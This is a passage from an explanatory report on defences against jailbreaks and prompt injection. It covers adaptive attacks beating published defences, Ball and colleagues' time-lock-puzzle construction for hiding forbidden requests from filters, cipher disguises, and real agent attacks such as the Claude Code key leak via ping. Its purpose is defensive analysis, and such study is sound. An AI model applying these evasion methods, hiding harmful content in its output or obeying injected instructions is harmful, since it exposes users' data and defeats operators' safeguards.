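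One of the defences was spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text, which had done well in the company's own experiments. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to stray from it. Nasr and colleagues found that a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while their rewriting attack, which adapted to each defence, succeeded over 95% of the time against both. Competition participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. A common approach was to present the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. Repeating the user's request does little to stop this, because the attacker's task appears to be a step towards fulfilling that request.

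Other kinds of defence did little better:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised instruction to resist jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

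MetaSecAlign had let through only 2% of the fixed attacks. The formula helps explain why training on attacks failed here although it had partly worked for images. Mądry and colleagues computed new attacks against the current weights throughout training. The developers of the language-model defences used examples they had prepared from known methods, so the inner search, the "max" in the formula, was largely missing. Early image defences trained on a fixed set of altered pictures had failed in the same way. A developer could get closer to the formula by training an attacking model, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, and repeatedly adding its latest successful attacks to the training examples, though the defence would then be about as good as the attacking model.

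The study's conditions favoured the attackers, who had large computing budgets, could see how confident detectors were about each attempt, and faced no account bans. It tested whether each defence could fail, not how much a criminal would have to spend to break it. It also tested most defences one at a time on models that are now more than a year old, and current models resist injections far better. The main lesson is that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to what an attacker could do next, because spotlighting and prompt sandwiching did not change between the 1% result and the 95% result.

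### Why a small failure rate matters

As the opening section showed, an attacker with an independent 1% chance at each attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success. If the developer cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693. This tenfold increase may not be much of an obstacle for someone whose software can send thousands of emails an hour.

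The calculation assumes independent attempts, so it understates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, as happened in the rewriting attack against spotlighting. The risk can also be lower than calculated if failures cluster in a few tasks. If attacks always succeed on one task in every hundred and never on the other 99, the average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one task at random and tries it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who makes one attempt on each of 100 randomly chosen tasks has a 63% chance of at least one success. The same average can therefore mean very different risks for a person whom a criminal has singled out and for a company with a million customers.

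The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that a company bans an account after a dozen failures, or that an attacker posts a successful attack online, where others can use it without failing first.

### Attacks are becoming more expensive

Independent tests show that some models have become much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological weapons and similar misuse. For the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public method. The later system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

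The testers still succeeded both times, and AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Progress was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives a figure of five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have put their strongest safeguards where they fear the worst harm.

AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort each developer puts into its defences. This is evidence against the hope that models will become secure simply by becoming more capable. It also partly supports the optimists, since engineers who work on a particular weakness seem to reduce it.

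In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence of improvement. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that monitor a conversation and block it if it becomes dangerous. According to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse more harmless questions. The version Anthropic announced in January 2026 adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses about one harmless question in 2,000.

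*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which paid testers spent about 1,736 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only one attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack did this for all eight.

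The earlier design had let through 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the test is too small to show how large it is. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

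An attacker who uses a jailbreak to get past a model's safeguards may also get worse advice than the model could otherwise give. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks, which disguise both the question and the answer, to a test of advanced science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right, but only 49% with one jailbreak and 32% with the other.

Automation could reverse some of these gains. In February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers that needs to know only whether the system has blocked an input. People had previously spent over 3,700 hours attacking those classifiers and found only one complete break. Once software can do this work, hours of expert effort are no longer a good measure of how hard a system is to break. The next section covers classifiers of this kind and their theoretical limits.

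### Is expensive the same as secure?

Cryptographers also measure security by the effort an attack takes. An encryption key is safe only because guessing it would take too much computation, so it would be unfair to dismiss a model's defence just because enough effort would break it. Nasr and colleagues accept this, but they distinguish an attack that no existing technology could carry out from one that takes a few days on a cluster of graphics processors.

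An even more important difference is how the attacker's work grows with the defender's effort. Adding one bit to a key takes its owner almost no effort and doubles the work of anyone trying to guess it, so the owner can choose a safety margin in advance. If attempts on a model are independent, making it ten times more reliable multiplies the attacker's work by ten, the same as adding a little over three bits to a key. By that measure, the eighteenfold fall in the success rate of GPT-Red's injections between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was worth about four bits. Developers also can't tell beforehand how much a further round of training will achieve.

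A universal jailbreak works for everyone who copies it until the developer blocks it, and the developer may not know that it exists. By contrast, someone who works out one encryption key has to start again with the next. The measured attack times are also only upper limits. One team took seven hours, but it may have missed a faster attack.

A model trained to resist attack is more like a safe than a key. A safe rated TL-30 is one that expert testers with tools failed to open within 30 minutes of working time. That delay is useful to a buyer who also has an alarm, because the police may arrive before the safe is opened. A company that runs a model on its own servers has the equivalent of an alarm if its staff notice a run of suspicious attempts, ban the account and fix the weakness. With an open-weight model, an attacker can work in private for as long as they like.

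Delay can also help society as a whole. AISI suggests that strong safeguards on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can use a new ability but most criminals can't. A software company could spend that time finding and fixing its own bugs. The buffer lasts until a model with the same ability but weaker safeguards becomes available. AISI has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

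## Filters on inputs and outputs, and the theorems about their limits

A company can also add filters without changing the model itself. An input filter screens each prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter screens each answer before it reaches the user. The simplest filters look for forbidden words, which attackers can easily avoid. Many services therefore use a second, smaller language model trained on examples to tell acceptable text from unacceptable. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are filters of this kind that anyone can download.

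The filter gives each text a score, and the company sets the score above which a text is refused. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are dangerous. At one setting, the filter might stop 95 of the dangerous prompts and wrongly refuse 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting might stop 99 dangerous prompts but refuse 50,000 harmless ones. Because dangerous prompts are rare, most of the prompts that even an accurate filter refuses are harmless.

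As Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains, adding a filter is much cheaper than retraining the model, especially when someone finds a jailbreak after release. A filter also works without access to the model's weights, so a hospital that pays to use another company's model can screen what its staff send and receive, even though it can't examine or retrain the model.

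Like a reference monitor, a filter checks an untrusted program from outside. But Android's kernel can stop a photo editor from opening a banking app's files without working out why the editor is trying to open them, so the kernel's check can be far simpler than the app. A filter has to work out how the model will interpret a piece of text. Anderson's panel wanted the checking mechanism to be small enough to analyse completely, but a language filter becomes easier to fool as it gets smaller.

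### Hiding a request in a puzzle

In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests by replacing each letter with another. They told the model how to decode each request and asked it to answer. Quanta Magazine reports that the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok weren't powerful enough to decode the text, so they let it through, and that the models then decoded it and gave the forbidden information.

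A developer could respond by training the filter on ciphers, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) describes a disguise that no fast filter can see through, however well the developer trains it. The disguise uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to create, but solving it takes an amount of computing that its creator chooses.

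In a toy version, you start with 2, square it, divide by 77 and keep the remainder. You then do the same to each remainder until you have squared ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so ten people would be no faster than one.

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 2¹⁰²⁴. A theorem of Euler's implies that adding (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 to the exponent doesn't change the remainder after division by 77. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is the same as for 2⁴, which is 16.

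With numbers this small, anyone can spot the repeating pattern or factor 77. In a real puzzle, the number that replaces 77 is hundreds of digits long and is the product of two secret primes. The creator knows the primes and gets the answer almost at once. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do all the squarings in order, and there might be billions.

An attacker can use the solution as a key to encrypt a forbidden request. The result looks like a long random number, and a filter could refuse any prompt that contains one, so Ball and colleagues hide the number in the wording of an ordinary prompt. For example, a program might write harmless prompts by using one random bit, a 0 or a 1, to make each choice between "short" and "long", "poem" and "story", and "cat" and "dog". If the attacker supplies the bits 0, 1 and 1, the program writes "Write a short story about a dog", and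 anyone who knows how the program works can recover 011 from the words. In real text the choices aren't equally likely, and much of the paper's technical work goes into recovering the bits despite that.

The whole attack has four steps:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the forbidden request with its solution.
2. The attacker turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into bits that look random, and uses those bits to choose the words of a harmless-looking prompt.
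3. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. Without the solution, it can't distinguish this prompt from an ordinary one.
4. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

### The prompt-filter theorem

Start with any language model and any program that writes harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues prove that there is a modified version of the model, and a way of writing attack prompts, for which three things are true:

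- The modified model responds to the hidden request almost exactly as the original would have responded to the same request in plain text.
- On nearly all harmless prompts, the modified model behaves just like the original.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the attack prompts from harmless ones, except by a small margin that shrinks as the attacker uses longer numbers.

The proof assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers have studied the problem for decades. A large enough quantum computer could find the primes. Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, which should resist quantum computers. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to every such puzzle.

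The theorem also requires harmless prompts to be varied enough to carry all the bits. Three choices are enough for the toy example, but a real puzzle would need thousands, so the prompt would have to be long. The forbidden requests must be rare among all possible messages, or ordinary prompts would sometimes trigger the hidden behaviour by accident. The filter must let harmless prompts through, because a filter that refused everything would trivially succeed. It also can't use the model's weights when it screens a prompt, though the filter's developer may have tested the model without limit beforehand.

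The theorem covers filters that are "much faster" than the model, meaning that they take far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where *t* is the number of steps the model takes to produce a token and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take far fewer than a million. A filter only ten times as fast as the model could fall outside the theorem. Commercial filters are often much smaller than the models they guard, but the theorem describes what happens as *t* grows and doesn't give a cut-off for any particular product.

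The steps that matter are those that have to happen one after another. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), the notes of a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, gives this as the reason a filter can't get around this limit by running many checks in parallel. Size is also an imperfect guide to a model's advantage over a filter, because a larger model does more calculations at once, which helps little with a chain of squarings. A model that writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers has a bigger advantage over a filter that has to decide immediately.

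Faster hardware doesn't help the defender if the model and the filter both run on it. Suppose the model has time for a million squarings and the filter for a thousand. If new chips make both 100 times faster, the model can do 100 million and the filter 100,000. The attacker then sets a puzzle that requires 100 million squarings. Creating the harder puzzle takes only about seven extra steps, because the shortcut lets the creator compute a power such as 2¹⁰⁰ by repeated squaring instead of a hundred doublings.

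In general, the puzzle creator's work grows with the number of digits in the number of squarings, while the solver's work grows with the number of squarings itself. The defender gains only by giving the filter a much larger share of the computing. A filter as large as the model would roughly double the computing needed for each answer, so companies prefer small filters.

### The output-filter theorem

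An output filter has more information than an input filter, because it receives both the prompt and the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters are also limited, even when they take longer to run than the model. They show that for any model whose answers are varied enough, there is a modified model whose answers are harmful by some measure of harm, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's harmless answers.

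In this construction, the model creates the puzzle and hides the harmful content in the wording of its answer. Creating a puzzle takes little computation, so the model can make one that is far too hard for any practical filter. The proof sets no time limit on solving the puzzle when measuring harm, because the measure represents what eventually happens in the world. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would also work, though only against weaker filters. For example, a criminal could wait a week for a computer to unlock an answer, but a filter on a chat service has to respond in seconds.

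This works only if the model is malicious, and in the formal proof the harmful content comes from the model itself, not from a user's request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that the measure of harm depends only on the answer, although the filter receives the prompt as well. This is a simplification, because "yes, that dose is safe" can be true after one question and deadly after another.

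Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harder cases, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. Their theorem shows that there is a measure of harm that no efficient filter can apply. They built that measure around a puzzle, and the theorem doesn't show that such business plans are impossible to judge.

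### Are the models too contrived?

The theorem proves that a model can exist that looks for puzzles in the wording of its prompts and obeys what it finds inside them. No developer would deliberately train such a model, and a company that trained its own model honestly has no reason to think it has this weakness. Marinov and Fitzgerald state explicitly that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model is open to jailbreaks.

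In their 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography that first looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on Ethereum, a network that runs programs for holding and transferring digital money. The thief used a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Ethereum flaw was already in a program that held real money, whereas somebody would have to build the model in the theorem. People are also more likely to remember the contrived weaknesses that turned out to matter than those that never did.

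Ball and colleagues' stronger reply is that someone who can't inspect a model doesn't know whether it contains hidden behaviour, so a filter that is supposed to guarantee safety from outside has to work for every possible model, including a malicious one. This matters to a government that has to rely on a foreign company's model, or to a business that downloads one from an unknown source. The undetectable backdoors described earlier show that even access to the weights may not reveal hidden behaviour. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem in which the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key. In those versions, no efficient filter works, however large it is.

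Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) add experiments in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the version published at a machine-learning conference. They gave 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two filters, Llama Guard 2 (8 billion weights) and a version of ShieldGemma (2 billion), then disguised the prompts with simple codes and tried again. The table shows the share of prompts each filter let through.

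| Disguise | Llama Guard 2 | ShieldGemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | 79% |
| ASCII codes | 66% | 78% |
| Morse code | 81% | 87% |
| Letter substitution | 81% | 92% |
| Caesar cipher (shifts every letter) | 88% | 92% |

The disguises clearly helped prompts get past Llama Guard, but ShieldGemma let most of the prompts through even without them. These figures don't measure how often a model would have decoded the prompt and given a useful answer, and Ball and colleagues give only two examples of the attack on a leading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The disguises also differ from the one in the theorem, which produces prompts that look ordinary. A prompt in Morse code looks strange, so a filter could refuse it without decoding it, though it would also refuse the few people with an innocent reason to send Morse code. Nobody has shown that an honestly trained model would respond to the theorem's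 prompts.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested whether filters still hit a limit when given more computing. Their filters could request several answers from a model and choose the one that seemed least risky. As the number of requests rose, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tested. But they used keywords to identify harmful answers, a method that can count a warning about malware as help with writing it, so some of the remaining harm may be measurement error. Even the filter they call "white-box-inspired" relied on the length of the answer and signs of the model's confidence, so the experiment provides little evidence about filters that examine a model's internal activity.

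Dutt and colleagues also argue that training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. That is true of most current training, but a probability above zero isn't necessarily a security problem. A random guess at a 256-bit encryption key also has some chance of being right. A defender needs to know how small the probability is and whether an attacker can raise it.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

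Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a broader claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He argues that no set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt, however the AI system is designed and however fast the filter runs. His argument extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules that covers arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable.

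Vassilev uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which defines a string's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but most strings of a million letters need a program almost as long as the string itself. Chaitin showed in 1974 that a fixed system of proof can't prove that any particular string is more complex than a certain limit, even though most long strings are.

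To apply this to AI, Vassilev considers all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many if prompts can be any length, because an attacker can always add harmless words to a forbidden request. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n*. For a blocked prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
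3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When it finds a valid proof of the statement for some *x*, it outputs that *x* and stops.
4. This program is short. It has to contain the number *n*, but a million takes only 20 bits to write down, and the rest of the program stays the same length whatever *n* is. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
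5. If the program ever stopped, a program shorter than *n* bits would have output *x*, and the statement it had just proved would be false. So it never finds a proof.

So infinitely many of these statements are true, and the checker can't prove any of them. This part of the argument is essentially Chaitin's theorem, and it holds as long as the checker accepts only valid proofs. Vassilev then writes, "Thus, there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

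That doesn't follow. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt. A filter doesn't need that length to refuse a request for a bomb recipe. Every prompt in the proof is also, by definition, one that the policy already blocks. Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives a different example of a statement to check, that a certain prompt is unacceptable, but the proof never shows that a statement of that kind is unprovable.

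Two simple policies show the gap. The first blocks every prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the proof applies and some facts about their complexity are unprovable, yet no harmful prompt gets through. The second, for a bank's chatbot, allows only 100 fixed questions, each with an answer that staff have approved in advance. It also blocks infinitely many prompts, so the proof applies again, but an attacker can only choose one of the 100 questions. Whether any of the answers is harmful depends on what the staff wrote.

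Vassilev's proof doesn't depend on whether the system is useful, so it can't distinguish a general chatbot from the bank's list. Vassilev could reasonably limit the claim to systems people would want to use, since a system that refuses everything is useless, but that claim would need a different proof.

The paper also has a version for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt and so allow only finitely many prompts. One case of the proof goes wrong there in a more basic way. If short programs can output all the blocked prompts, the statement about complexity is false for every one of them. Vassilev counts the checker's inability to verify the statement as support for the theorem, but a checker should reject a false statement. With finitely many prompts, a perfect filter could in principle be a list with the right decision for each. Vassilev rightly says that nobody could test them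 all, but that is because there are too many, and showing it doesn't require Gödel's theorem.

*IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, according to NIST's record for Vassilev (2026). The preprint's abstract opens by announcing an extension of Gödel's theorem, but the first sentence of NIST's listing for the published version refers to "information-theoretic limitations" and doesn't mention Gödel. In its June press release, NIST still claimed that for any AI system, there is always a prompt that will get an attacker who finds it past the guardrails. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated this as a proven result. No mathematician appears to have published a reply.

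Vassilev's practical advice is still sensible. NIST summarises it as searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The adaptive attacks in the previous section are good evidence for following this advice, and that evidence does not depend on Gödel's theorems.

Ball and colleagues credit David Glukhov and colleagues with an earlier argument that some questions about whether an output is harmful are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. For instance, if a model writes software, no filter can always determine what that software will do. This follows from Rice's theorem, which a later section covers. A filter could still refuse any program it can't verify, but it would then block many harmless ones.

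### Defences the theorems leave open

The prompt-filter theorem covers filters that are much weaker than the model and can't look inside it. It doesn't rule out filters that are closer to the model in computing power or that can see its internal activity. The model in the theorem has to decrypt the hidden request before answering it, and the request then exists in plain form somewhere in the model's computation. A monitor with access to that computation could read the request there without having to decrypt it. Anthropic's newer classifiers use the model's internal activity in this way, which helps explain how they can add so little computation.

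Such a monitor works only if it can interpret what is happening inside the model. Nobody has proved that it, or a filter as powerful as the model, would always succeed. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem doesn't rule out such a filter, but an attacker might fool it with prompts designed for the filter itself. They also ask why anyone who had a trustworthy filter of that power would still use the untrusted model. One answer is that a company may not fully trust either, and an attacker would then have to fool both at once. This helps less if both are copies of the same model with the same weaknesses.

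An output filter would also defeat the attack in the prompt-filter theorem whenever harm is easy to recognise, because the model answers in plain text. The attacker would have to get the model to disguise its answer as well. As the previous section described, jailbreaks that did this made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, though a more capable model might be less affected.

A filter can also rewrite a prompt instead of accepting or refusing it. If "Write a short story about a dog" becomes "Please write me a brief tale about a puppy", the hidden bits may be lost while the meaning survives. Ball and colleagues prove that rewriting also fails in some cases. Their proof uses a model and an attacker that share a secret watermark, a hidden pattern in the wording. It requires the pattern to survive every change the filter is allowed to make, and no known watermark survives all possible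 edits. A filter that paraphrases heavily could therefore still work, though it might spoil prompts whose exact wording matters, such as a request to proofread a contract.

The remaining option is to refuse more often, and some theorems show that this can work. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 result by Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser about classifiers that may answer "I don't know". Suppose that each request has a danger score, and that requests are harmful above some unknown cut-off and safe below it. The training examples include safe requests with scores up to 3 and harmful ones from 7 upwards. The cut-off must lie between 3 and 7, so the classifier can judge a score of 2 or 8 with certainty and should decline to judge a score of 5. No request an attacker chooses can make the classifier give a wrong answer. More examples narrow the gap, so the classifier refuses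 honest users less often.

This guarantee depends on the true rule being one of the rules the classifier considers. A single cut-off on a known score meets that condition by assumption. Nobody has found a comparable description of harmful requests in ordinary language, where the same question about a poison might come from a novelist, a worried parent or a murderer. The bank with 100 approved questions avoids the problem by giving up almost everything that makes a language model useful. A company whose system falls between the bank's list and an open-ended chatbot can gain certainty by refusing more requests, but for most uses it can't yet calculate how much.

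## Restricting what an AI agent can do

Before an agent acts, software outside the model can check whether the rules allow the action, which is simpler than judging what a piece of text means, as a filter must. On this basis, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted, like an app on a phone. The software that turns the model's output into emails, file changes and payments can block any action the rules don't allow.

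Under the proposal, the reference monitor refuses a forbidden request whether it came from a prompt injection, a mistake by the model or a backdoor learned in training. A better-trained model would make fewer such requests, but the security argument should hold for any model, including a hostile one. The monitor must withstand any request from the model, just as an operating system's kernel must withstand any request from a hostile program.

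### Access, checks and flows

Few agents follow the principle of least privilege. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents typically have all their tools available for every task. OpenAI advises users in its documentation to enable only the connectors a task requires, which leaves the choice to people who may know little about security.

Anderson required the monitor to run on every access, a property usually called *complete mediation*. This is difficult with agents because they can often reach the same result in several ways. For example, blocking the email tool does little to stop data theft if the agent can also open a web address that has the stolen data written into it.

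Neither rule controls what an agent does with data it is allowed to have. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload finished software to a server. Access control can only grant or refuse the key. *Information-flow control* also attaches a label to the key, keeps the label on the data wherever it goes, and checks it before anything leaves the system. The agent could then send the key to that one server and nowhere else.

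Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. Once the agent has read this email from a stranger, the software marks the agent's later requests as untrusted, and the monitor blocks the email to the attacker without anyone having to recognise the instruction as an attack. But applied this simply, the rule also blocks the summary that the user wanted.

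### Eleven attacks

Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 real attacks on AI products, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the same cases. Its table assigns each attack to the principles it violated:

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information-flow control | 11 | Microsoft's Copilot hid a user's private data in a link, which sent the data to the attacker when the user clicked it. |
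| Least privilege | 6 | Devin, a coding agent, could make any service on its machine public, and exposed its whole file system. |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Command-line tools passed on a model's output without checking it for codes that control the terminal. |
| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | Amp, another coding agent, could edit the list of commands it was allowed to run without asking. |
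| Allowing for human error | 2 | A web page got an agent to paste a hidden command into a terminal, a trick that also works on people. |

Gaps in an agent's restrictions are easy to miss, as one of the cases shows. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and ping an address that contained them. The computer had to look up the address first, and the lookup sent the keys to the attacker.

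The counts are rough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the `ping` attack under least privilege and information flow, although it also looks like a failure of complete mediation. For two other attacks, the paper's text mentions violations that its table leaves out. All 11 attacks count as information flow violations partly because the category is broad, covering both secrets that leave the system and strangers' instructions that enter it. The attacks also aren't a random sample, since Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the earlier paper, had published 10 of them.

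Still, the cases support the proposal in that none of the suggested defences depends on making the model better at spotting tricks. Amp's developers, for instance, could have made the settings file read-only for the agent. Other defences are less complete. To stop the Copilot attack, Microsoft would need to know which web addresses are safe, and nobody can list them all.

### Permission to post one comment

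The opening section described an agent whose user tells it to comment on item 745 in an issue tracker and then asks for a summary. The tracker in the original example is GitLab, a website for managing software projects. To post the comment, the agent needs only that item's page and its comment box. Christodorescu and colleagues would therefore deny it access to everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session, which might include a logged-in email account.

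Under these rules, an attacker who has posted instructions on the page can do little damage. The agent might post the wrong words, but it can't open the user's email.

When the user asks for the summary, the agent no longer needs to write in the comment box, so the new policy should withdraw that permission. If a language model writes the policy from the whole conversation, a stranger could influence the policy by leaving a comment that every summary must also go to a certain address.

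The safe solution is to erase the agent's context and derive the policy from the user's new request alone. But this also erases the agent's record of everything it has done so far. If the user had asked, "Has anyone objected to what you posted?", the agent would be unable to identify what it had posted.

The task can also grow while the agent is working. Issue 745 may depend on another issue, and a helpful agent would read both before writing its summary. The policy doesn't allow that, because the user never mentioned the second issue. The agent can stop and ask the user, or the system can let text on a web page widen the agent's permissions, which is what an attacker would want. Android largely avoids this problem because an app has a fixed purpose and its developer can choose the permissions in advance.

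Christodorescu and colleagues propose policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new rule would change the agent's total permissions. This would help users see what they were agreeing to, but they would still have to decide whether the second issue was worth reading.

### Turning requests into rules

A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly even if it is the wrong rule. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a formal policy correctly translates the user's words only if both permit the same actions in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check this exactly, because the words are ambiguous. For example, a home address might be sensitive in one email but not in another that orders a parcel.

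Most systems that translate requests into policies use a language model to do it and don't verify the result. The paper divides the missing work into three problems, all still open. Developers have to define what words such as "sensitive" mean in a particular system. They have to restrict the form of requests and policies enough to compare the two reliably. They also need a limit on how far a policy can differ from the request, even as the task changes.

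Choosing from ready-made rules is easier than writing new ones. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a sandbox for browser agents that works this way. A website's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write small policies in advance, such as "view the shopping cart" or "place an order if the total is below a chosen amount". A language model selects the policies a task needs and fills in the amount, and the user confirms the choice. The model receives only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so a malicious web page can't affect the selection.

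The best models chose correctly more than 94% of the time. The remaining errors could leave an agent unable to finish its task or give it more access than it needs. If a request is too vague, such as "follow the commands on this website", the system grants no permissions. This is safe, but people often use agents because they don't want to spell out every step.

*ceLLMate* also deals with a problem specific to agents that use a mouse and keyboard. A rule that lets an agent click at position (246, 1023) is meaningless, because a click there might open an email on one screen and delete it on another. Rules about which sites an agent may visit are also easy to get around. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from opening a site directly, it could still search for the site and click on the result.

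Their solution is to check the requests the browser sends to a website's server. Whatever the agent clicks on, placing an Amazon order produces a recognisable request, and the monitor can compare the total with the user's limit. But a rule that allows orders under $50 would allow two orders of $49, so the monitor may also have to count orders.

For this to work, someone has to list what each website's requests do. Meng and colleagues wrote a list for GitLab by hand, covering 51 operations. If a list leaves out an important operation, the agent is no better protected for that operation than it is today. Their prototype also handles only single requests, so it would not cover the follow-up question about issue 745. It doesn't track where data came from either, so if an agent has permission to post a comment, an attacker's text could still determine what the comment says.

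### How labels spread

Information-flow control could fill that last gap, but it has a problem of its own. Suppose Ana works for a company that has these three documents:

| Document | Who may read it |
| --- | --- |
| Press release | Anyone |
| Product plan | Ana, Ben and Chen |
| Salary list | Ana and Ben |

Ana asks an agent to read all three and then email Chen the launch date, which is in the press release. Under the standard rule, text derived from several documents may go only to people who are allowed to read every one of them. For the agent's email, that means:

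anyone ∩ {Ana, Ben, Chen} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}

The monitor therefore stops the email, although the date is public.

In an ordinary program, an engineer could trace the date back to the press release and show that the salary list had no effect on it. A language model computes each word from everything in its context, so nobody can yet rule out an effect. The caution is reasonable, because an injected instruction might get the model to hide a salary in the wording of a harmless message. The restriction also applies to everything the agent writes later in the session, a problem researchers call *label creep*. If it goes far enough, every piece of text carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

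Trust behaves in the same way. If one email out of 20 comes from a stranger, the agent's summary of all 20 is untrusted.

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, limits label creep by hiding data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns text with a stricter label than anything the planning model has seen, the software stores the text and gives the model only a name for it. The model can issue a command to send "document 3" to Ben without reading it. If the task needs a summary, a second model with no tools reads the document, and the software stores that summary under a name too.

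Sometimes the planning model needs more information before it can choose an action. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in the inbox, for example, the second model can check for a request and output only yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can then influence the plan by at most one bit. The attacker can still corrupt the text the second model produces, for instance by getting it to write an empty summary.

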